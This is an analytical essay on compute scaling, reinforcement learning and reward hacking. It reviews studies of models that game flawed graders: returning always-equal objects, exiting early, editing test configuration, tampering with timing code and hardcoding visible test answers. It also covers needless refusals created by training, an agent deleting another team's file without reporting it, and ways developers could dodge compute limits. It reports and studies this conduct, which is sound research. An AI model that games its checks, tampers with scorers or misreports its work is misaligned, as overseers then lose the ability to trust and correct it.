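Projections to 2030 describe what would be possible, not what companies will do. The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ operations could be technically feasible by then, 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. A 400-fold increase takes 3.7 years if compute grows 5-fold a year, but 6.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold. Even the limit set by a single constraint is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through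 2030* estimates that the supply of chips could support a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰.

Spending is also rising quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling every year. But this money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it doesn't measure the size of training runs.

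Individual models can depart from the trend. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but it used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI expected a return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long".

A disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 gives a bigger reason to doubt Epoch AI's growth rate. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One reply points out that the largest Claude models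 could be among the exceptions, so the disclosure does not contradict Epoch AI's trend in the biggest runs. However, Anthropic also says that outsiders have often overestimated its compute. Epoch AI has to estimate the figures for companies that don't publish them, so its growth rate for recent years may be too high.

Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would let a developer match today's model a year later with a sixth of the compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

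Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, by contrast, calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even if no single run is enormous. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones, so it is hard to credit a gain to compute or algorithms alone.

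Algorithmic progress makes it harder to infer optimisation pressure from compute. A better reinforcement learning algorithm can move the policy further with each operation, and a count of operations would not reflect that increase.

### How much of it goes to reinforcement learning

Pretraining also raises a score, but it puts no pressure on a proxy reward because the text is fixed. On text it has never seen, the model can improve its score only by predicting well. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores outputs that the model itself produces, so training can move the model towards outputs that the grader scores incorrectly.

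Reinforcement learning began as such a small part of training that developers could increase it enormously without much effect on the total. Suppose it takes up 1% of a run, and the developer then expands it while leaving pretraining unchanged:

| Increase in reinforcement learning compute | Increase in total training compute | Reinforcement learning's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% |
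| 10 times | 1.09 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 2 times | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 11 times | 91% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute barely changes the total compute of a training run. The total becomes a better guide once reinforcement learning makes up most of the run, because reinforcement learning compute can then grow hardly any faster than the total.

OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold between o1 and o3, two of its early reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* sketches what would happen if such jumps continued. They cannot continue for long at that pace once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of a frontier training run.

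Companies rarely publish how they currently split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's disclosure sets only an upper limit, because if a whole model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so did its reinforcement learning. Models with the same pretraining loss but very different abilities offer indirect evidence, since most of the difference probably comes from later stages of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 give figures from Kaplan's article. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

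| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so the losses are comparable only within each company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. The two Fable models date from June and August 2026, so training after the main pretraining stage was apparently still adding a good deal of capability. The scores don't measure how much compute those gains required, and models such as o3 also benefit from reasoning for longer when they answer.

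Pretraining has advanced alongside reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen between 4 and 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores have not accelerated as much. A year of rapid progress can therefore include large improvements in pretraining, which puts no direct pressure on any grader.

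Kaplan goes further and argues that stronger pretraining may make models behave better. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic post-trained four models in the same period, then ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. The scores improved with the strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it otherwise would.

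If the pattern is real, estimating risk from total compute can get wrong whether the risk rises or falls, as well as by how much. A developer that used more compute for pretraining would have a higher total and perhaps a safer model. A developer facing a limit on pretraining might take a smaller model and optimise it much harder with reinforcement learning, which is the outcome Kaplan fears.

### From operations to nats

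Under best-of-n, divergence grows slowly with compute. Once n is large, drawing ten times as many answers adds only about 2.3 nats. If a developer's compute grew fivefold each year and all of it went into drawing more answers, the divergence would rise by 1.6 nats a year.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy away from the original much faster than best-of-n sampling does. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Changes accumulate because each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, whereas best-of-n always samples from the original policy.

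The divergence grows with the square of the number of steps because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes. If every step moves the policy about equally far in roughly the same direction, the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the divergence grows with the square of that number. If the steps went in random directions, the divergence would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

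The table compares the two methods, starting each at the divergence of best-of-16. It assumes that all the extra compute goes into more answers or more steps and that the square rule continues to hold.

| Compute | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 1.8 nats | 1.8 nats |
| 2 times | 2.5 nats | 7.3 nats |
| 5 times | 3.4 nats | 46 nats |
| 10 times | 4.1 nats | 184 nats |

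These numbers show how quickly divergence can grow within each method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same amount of overoptimisation, so the 45-fold difference at the bottom of the table does not mean that the second method does 45 times as much damage.

The last column is also an extreme case, because many developers use a KL penalty, and the policy then settles at a divergence that depends on the penalty's strength. If rewards under the starting policy follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy under a penalty of strength τ has a divergence of 1/(2τ²), which is 2 nats when τ is 0.5 and 8 nats when τ is 0.25. This divergence doesn't depend on compute, so more training only brings the policy closer to the ideal one.

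Other training settings also affect how much pressure a given amount of compute adds. The algorithm that Gao and colleagues used discourages each update from moving the policy far from its recent versions, which they say makes the policy diverge from the original much more slowly. Training steps also use compute without adding pressure when nearly every answer gets the same mark, as happened to Arunkumar and colleagues' policy when the checker assessed only its decisions.

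Even without these complications, compute is not the same as the number of steps. The compute for reinforcement learning depends on the number of steps, the number of answers in each step, the length of those answers and the operations needed for each token. A developer with ten times the budget could choose any of the following:

- Ten times as many steps on the same tasks. By the square rule, this produces about 100 times the divergence.

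- Ten times as many answers in each step. The updates become less noisy, but there are no more of them.

- Answers ten times as long, so that the model can reason for longer. The number of updates again stays the same.

- Ten times as many tasks, each with its own grader. The run is longer, but the policy makes no more attempts against any one grader than before.

The last option spreads out the pressure, but using more graders gives training more chances to find a flaw. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and that Kaplan warns intense optimisation can amplify an oversight in even one of them. If each environment independently had a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, a set of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such flaw.

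A developer can calculate a minimum for the pressure on a pass/fail grader without knowing the compute at all. If training raises the pass rate on a task from p to q, the divergence on that task must be at least

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

because the policy has to move at least that much probability from failing answers to passing ones. Going from 50% to 90% requires at least 0.4 nats and going from 1% to 90% at least 3.8. If only one answer in a million passed at the start, reaching 90% requires at least 12.1 nats.

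Success on harder tasks therefore takes more optimisation pressure, however efficiently the developer trains. These are also the tasks where exploits are most likely to be more common than honest solutions. A developer who uses a larger budget to move from easy problems to very hard ones may raise the risk more than one who uses it to repeat the easy problems many more times.

### What further reinforcement learning achieves

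Performance seems to improve slowly with reinforcement learning compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares this improvement with the gains from using more compute when the model answers, based on OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models. Developers typically needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute for answering. If the same relationship held for smaller increases, ten times as much reinforcement learning compute would give about the same gain as tripling the compute used for answering.

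Ord argues that reinforcement learning compute could multiply as it did between o1 and o3 only because it started from a very low base, and that such increases will soon become impractical. Most further gains from this kind of training would then require models to reason for longer. Even if he is right, reinforcement learning compute could still grow along with total budgets.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) reports experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Performance followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, and levelled off at a ceiling that differed between training methods. Near such a ceiling, a tenfold increase in compute adds little to the proxy reward.

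A policy may still be changing when its performance curve is flat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers changed each model's beliefs about the grader to see how much its behaviour depended on those beliefs.

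They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
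|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty, but they showed that it depended on the model's belief about the grader's preferences.

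The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the supposed preferences were about style, such as which type of quotation mark to use. The models again sided with the grader more often as the run went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the rise was not due to the models becoming more susceptible to the documents in general.

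This is evidence that extra reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, and it is more direct than a count of operations. But it comes from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Højmark and colleagues also expect models that better understand their own situation to discover reward-seeking more readily, even if reinforcement learning compute stays fixed. If so, better pretraining could increase the risk without adding optimisation pressure.

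### A better index than total compute

Total training compute can be a poor measure of the pressure on proxy rewards. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but the pressure probably rose, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model that depends heavily on reinforcement learning, whereas GPT-4.5 got most of its ability from pretraining. Total compute is more informative over many years, because if budgets keep growing fivefold each year, there will be room for much more reinforcement learning. But an outsider cannot use it to tell which of two current models came under more pressure.

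Lawmakers nevertheless rely on total training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵, according to 机器之心. The lower threshold would cover more models, but it would not distinguish those trained with a little reinforcement learning from those trained with a lot.

The compute spent on reinforcement learning would be a better measure of pressure on the proxy, and the number of updates against each grader while it stays unchanged would be better still. Within a single training method, the KL divergence on each group of tasks also helps show how far those updates moved the policy. Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy reward as another measure, because training directly raises it. To compare graders, a developer would need to put their scores on a common scale, for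 example by converting each change in pass rate into the minimum KL divergence needed to produce it.

None of these measures would reliably detect a narrow exploit. Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny but well-targeted change can substantially alter behaviour while KL divergence stays small, as the rare-flaw example also showed. Developers therefore need to track both the pressure and the gap between the proxy reward and an independent measure of quality. They need to do this separately for each grader, because an average over thousands of environments could hide a large gap in one of them.

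If regulators turned an index into a limit, it would also become a target. Kaplan raises this objection to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. 机器之心 explains that a developer could make its loss look worse by changing how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of pretraining, with no damage to the finished model and almost no commercial cost. A developer could similarly get around a limit on the number of reinforcement learning updates by making fewer, larger ones. Such records would be more useful to someone who could inspect the training run itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to that of their own staff, and those evaluators could compare the number of updates with changes in each grader's scores.

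## Whether stronger models and longer searches exploit proxies more

Developers can use more compute to train a more capable model, to train longer against the same grader, or to search longer for high-scoring outputs after training. Researchers have varied each of these and measured how often AI systems exploit their proxy rewards. The evidence is clearest that longer training against a flawed grader makes exploitation worse. Longer searches often fail to close the gap between proxy and true reward, and sometimes widen it. More capable models exploit some graders more and others less.

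### Early evidence from simulated worlds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations using nine flawed proxy rewards. Some gave a legitimate goal too little weight, some replaced a goal with something similar, and one measured the goal in only part of a road network. The researchers then enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

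| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Sudden fall |
| Road traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Road traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Sudden fall |
| COVID-19 policy | Too little weight on health | No fall |
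| COVID-19 policy | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
| Atari game Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Atari game Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Blood glucose control | Health risk in place of cost to the patient | Gradual fall |

The traffic simulation gives an example of a sudden fall. The agent controls a few cars among many that behave like human drivers, and its proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learn to merge onto the highway, slightly slowing the cars already there, while larger networks learn to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. This raises the average speed because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the slip road, but it leaves the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

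Testing only the small networks would have given a developer little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to catch such changes with detectors that compared each network's behaviour with that of a trusted small or medium-sized network. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

The researchers also made agents stronger without enlarging them. In Riverraid, they trained agents for longer on the proxy reward that ignored smooth movement. The true reward first rose and then fell, although larger networks had not lowered it under the same proxy. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing for infections slightly lowered the true reward, again with no clear change in the proxy reward.

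Greater ability also helped in one case, where an agent that lost points for shooting had to survive by flying well. Larger networks flew better and scored more points in the game. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so a patient who cared mainly about cost was worse off.

Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so the falls in five of their nine cases can't be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. Their agents also learned from scratch by trial and error, with no prior information about how people write graders. Still, the study shows that a flaw can be harmless with a weak agent and damaging with a strong one, and that the change can be abrupt.

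### Training for longer against the same grader

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter language model through reinforcement learning on programming problems. The grader ran an incomplete set of tests and had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compared as equal to any answer, exit before the tests finished, or alter a file that configured the tests. The researchers measured the true reward with a complete set of tests that was not used in training.

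The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of solutions were hacks, which the researchers defined as solutions that passed at least 80% of the incomplete tests and less than 10% of the complete ones.

The model's reasoning changed too. At step 20 it sorted a list without exploiting the tests. By step 40 it had found the object that compares as equal to everything and described this as a correct solution. At step 140 it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

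These results alone can't separate the effect of more training from the effect of the grader. To do that, Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when 40% of its solutions were hacks, and continued training the copies with different rewards:

- With the original flawed tests, hacking continued to rise towards 65%.

- With the complete tests, it fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%.

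- With random rewards, it ran at between 4% and 7%.

More steps therefore increased hacking only when the reward favoured it. However, training with the complete tests did not erase what the model had learned. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, the hack rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The loopholes were deliberate, and a developer might have closed them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for the same effect in models that other organisations had trained for ordinary use. It compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings. In one setting, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty and the grading program checked only the format of the answers. A model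 counted as gaming this setting if it invented an answer without mentioning the missing description.

In all four pairs, the later model exploited its task more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Ability is the main confounder, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The later models might also have acquired habits of reasoning that make exploits easier to find, even if they were never rewarded for an exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training runs, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

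The size of the effect also depends heavily on the test. In their settings, DeepSeek's R1 exploited tasks 56% more often than DeepSeek-V3, the model it came from. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a different benchmark on which the rate was 23 times as high for R1-Zero, another version trained with reinforcement learning, as for V3 (13.9% against 0.6%). The survey treats the comparison as suggestive for one family of models and does not infer a general effect of scale from rates in different models.

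*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested whether models find loopholes that nobody tells them about. The researchers built four training environments, described in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*. In the first, a model could earn reward by refusing harmful requests only when their style resembled a test. In the second, it reported whether its own answers were correct and was rarely audited. The third rewarded summaries for word-for-word overlap with a reference, and the fourth left a score field open to editing.

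Base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained to reason in writing often learned these exploits. Some models found an exploit by chance, earned a reward and repeated it, whereas the summary metric rewarded bad summaries from the start. In some cases a model's ordinary performance stayed level or improved as the exploit spread, so a developer who watched only that performance would have missed the exploit. The exploits transferred to other tasks, though the paper calls this transfer limited. Several lasted longer when a model learned them through reinforcement learning than by imitating another model.

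### Does training create failures or only expose them?

A model may have exploited its grader before reinforcement learning began. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these earlier failures from new ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. A much larger model from the same family, which was not used in training, judged 320 test answers.

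Apart from a length penalty of 0.01 points per word, their simplest reward depended only on whether the model refused. Refusing a dangerous request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while refusing a harmless request lost 1.5 and answering it earned 1.5. After the 2-billion-parameter model was trained with this reward, the judge classed 42.6% of its answers as reward hacking, mostly needless refusals and empty templates.

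Yao and colleagues then looked only at answers that scored higher on the training reward than the same model's answers from before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacks made up a larger share of these answers than of all answers, and the researchers concluded that training had actively created failures. The measure can't establish this, because the earlier answer may already have been a hack. If a model needlessly refused a harmless question both before and after training, and the second refusal scored higher because it was shorter, the measure would count it as a newly rewarded failure.

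A direct comparison of old and new answers gives better evidence. The judge scored both out of 10, and the 2-billion-parameter model's average fell by 0.98 points after training with the simpler reward. Based on one AI judge's scores, then, that reward made answers worse on average. When the researchers trained the same model with a reward that also compared answers with a reference solution, its average rose by 0.21 points, although 40% of answers scored lower than before.

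### Searching for longer

A developer can also search for longer without changing the model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could run a visible set of tests that checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as real users would use them. For a database, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results, and the hidden tests covered queries that did both.

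The researchers measured the gap between the two pass rates in roughly 2,000 runs. They used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked each agent to improve its code by revising a single version, keeping the best version so far, or exploring a branching tree of versions.

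The visible pass rate was close to its maximum in most settings, but the typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search. Codex and Claude Code started with a smaller typical gap than OpenCode, and their gap grew in the later steps. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap often grew as the search went on. Keeping the best version so far made the typical gap steadier but did not close it.

One run, in which an agent was writing a C compiler, shows how a longer search can discard good work. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of visible tests and 43% of hidden ones. Later the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version could only look up results for those programs, so it passed 97% of visible tests but no hidden ones. The search selected it because its visible score was higher.

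Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden pass rates reward hacking, but much of it is better described as an unintended shortfall. A widening gap doesn't prove that the code is getting worse, because the hidden pass rate may be rising, but more slowly than the visible one.

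Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the database gap from 35 points to 9 but increased the compiler gap by 25 points, apparently because the agent could not satisfy so many conflicting demands at once.

An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, measured the effect of search length more directly. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The proxy was the speed of each program by itself, and the true measure was how fast a complete AI model trained when it used the program. The proxy improved without any improvement in the true measure in 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and in 57.8% after 100.

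Part of this rise would occur even without exploitation. A task counts only once the proxy has improved, and a longer search gives more tasks time to reach that point. A faster component may also fail to speed up a large system if another part limits its speed. The result shows that the proxy became less reliable as the search continued, but it doesn't show how often agents cheated.

Reasoning for longer before answering is another form of search, but its effect is weaker. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six exploited their tasks more often at high effort, but in three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. Two Claude models exploited tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level of reasoning.

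### More capable models

In SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all models scored close to the maximum on visible tests, but weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests. The comparison is rough, because the models came from different companies and the researchers ranked them by a general knowledge test. Strong models still had large gaps, and Claude Code's were between 43 and 48 points under all three search methods.

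Yao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using four sizes of the same model:

| Parameters | Hacking when the reward checks only for refusal | Hacking when it also checks against a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

With 320 test answers, the difference between the two largest models under the simpler reward could easily be chance, but the overall decline could not.

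The reward may explain why size helped. Suppose a model thinks a request has probability p of being dangerous. Under the simpler reward, refusing earns an average of 4.5p − 1.5 points and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p, before the length penalty. Refusing is better whenever p is above one third. A model that often can't tell a harmless image from a dangerous one will therefore refuse many harmless requests, while a more perceptive model will be unsure less often.

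However, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave worse answers than before training in 54.9% of comparisons. In a more extreme test, the researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, whatever the image showed. An accurate reading of the image could not score higher. With one training algorithm, the hacking rate stayed at 67–68% at all sizes tested, and the share of harmless requests that received worse answers rose from 79.5% at 2 billion parameters to 86.1% at 8 billion. With another algorithm, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% over the same range, so the effect of size also depends on the training algorithm.

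Greater capability makes both honest solutions and exploits easier to find, and whether the hack rate rises or falls depends on the balance between them. Suppose a small model solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and exploits the grader in 0.1%. About 9% of its passing answers are then exploits. If a larger model solves the task honestly in 10% of attempts and exploits the grader in 0.2%, exploits are twice as common but make up only 2% of passing answers. If neither model can solve the task honestly, all passing answers are exploits, and the larger model produces twice as many at the same exploit rates.

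Results on task length fit this account. In SpecBench, the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. If developers give stronger models harder work to match their ability, the models may exploit their graders as often as before.

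IBM Research reports the opposite trend: in its four environments, exploits became more frequent as models became more capable. Those environments contained loopholes that a model could use without doing the task well, so extra skill did not make the exploits unnecessary. The models were also improving during training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of capability from the effect of longer training on a flawed reward.

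### Graders that an agent can reach

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise a fixed reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. One possible reason is that the policy can only submit text and receive a score. It cannot read the reward model's parameters or change the score it outputs. A coding agent, by contrast, may be able to open the test files or write a program that interferes with the tests as they run. A more capable agent should be better at both.

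According to OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR detected attempts at reward hacking in about 1% of o3's task attempts overall. But on a task that involved speeding up an operation on a graphics processor, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs (21%). In some of those runs, it replaced the timing functions so that they would record an implausibly short time. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* notes that METR also published a post about unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks that includes this one.

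With only 24 runs, the true rate on that task could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%. The task differs from others in access to the scoring code, but also in asking for the best possible score instead of a correct answer, which gives the agent a reason to keep looking for improvements. METR tested early versions of a finished model, so we cannot tell from the figures whether size, training length or something else made o3 behave this way.

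METR's results for o3 help with a weakness of the experiments that plant loopholes, because METR was measuring what o3 could do and had not trained it to cheat. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that researchers have already shown that models can exploit graders, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions. It discusses a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments that were progressively easier to game. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward function, but in less than 1% of cases.

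A model can learn to exploit a grader without reading it. Beigi and colleagues' model was given only the problem statements, not the tests or a list of loopholes, and still learned all three exploits by trial and error. This was possible because the grader ran the model's programs alongside the tests, so a program could change its own result. A policy can't exploit a reward model that scores text this way, even with information about how the reward model works.

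Access to the grader cannot fully explain the disagreement, though. Pan and colleagues' agents could not read or alter their rewards, yet larger networks exploited those rewards more in five of nine cases. SpecBench's agents could run the visible tests without limit, yet stronger models had smaller gaps.

The range of model sizes may explain some of the difference. Gao and colleagues' larger policy was only five times the size of their smaller one, whereas Pan and colleagues enlarged their networks at least a hundredfold. If exploitation begins suddenly at some level of ability, a fivefold comparison can easily miss it. Gao and colleagues also compared policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Most of the later experiments instead compared models at the end of training or search, when a larger model may have moved further from its starting policy.

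Wahi points out that a fair comparison of optimisation methods has to keep the environment and the available actions fixed, and the same applies to comparisons of models. New models often come with new tools. If a developer gives a new model access to files that its predecessor could not open, and those files include the answer key, any extra exploitation may have little to do with the model's size.

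## Whether falling rates of visible cheating mean the problem is receding

In independent tests published in December 2026, several of the newest and most capable models cheated the least. This is the best recent evidence against the argument that growing compute steadily pushes AI systems towards exploiting their graders, since if that were true, these models should cheat the most. The strength of this evidence depends on whether developers have made their models less inclined to cheat, or have only made cheating rarer on the tests in use and harder to see.

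### Low rates in an independent test

The company Gray Swan writes its own safety benchmarks and keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. It counts as cheating if an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

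| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

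The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models also cheated less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model stayed below 20%. The Google comparison is loose, though, because Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models.

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which an agent always cheats adds 4 percentage points. A rate of 4.1% could mean occasional cheating in many scenarios or constant cheating in one. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in one scenario, and never in the others, would get Astra's rate of 0.8%. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Intervals that wide make it hard to rank the leading models, but they cannot explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan pays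 for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, reported less encouraging results in July 2026. All five models it tested cheated, in about 8% to 14% of runs, though nobody had prompted them to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the tests, in which a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The task requires hacking, but a model cheats if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules forbid.

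The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%. With that many runs, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear trend in cheating rates with capability.

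The 12.6% and 1.1% rates for OpenAI's Sol models are not comparable, so they do not show that cheating fell in a few months. One test involves hacking under strict rules, the other involves ordinary office and programming work, and the two organisations define cheating differently.

### Compute and alignment training change together

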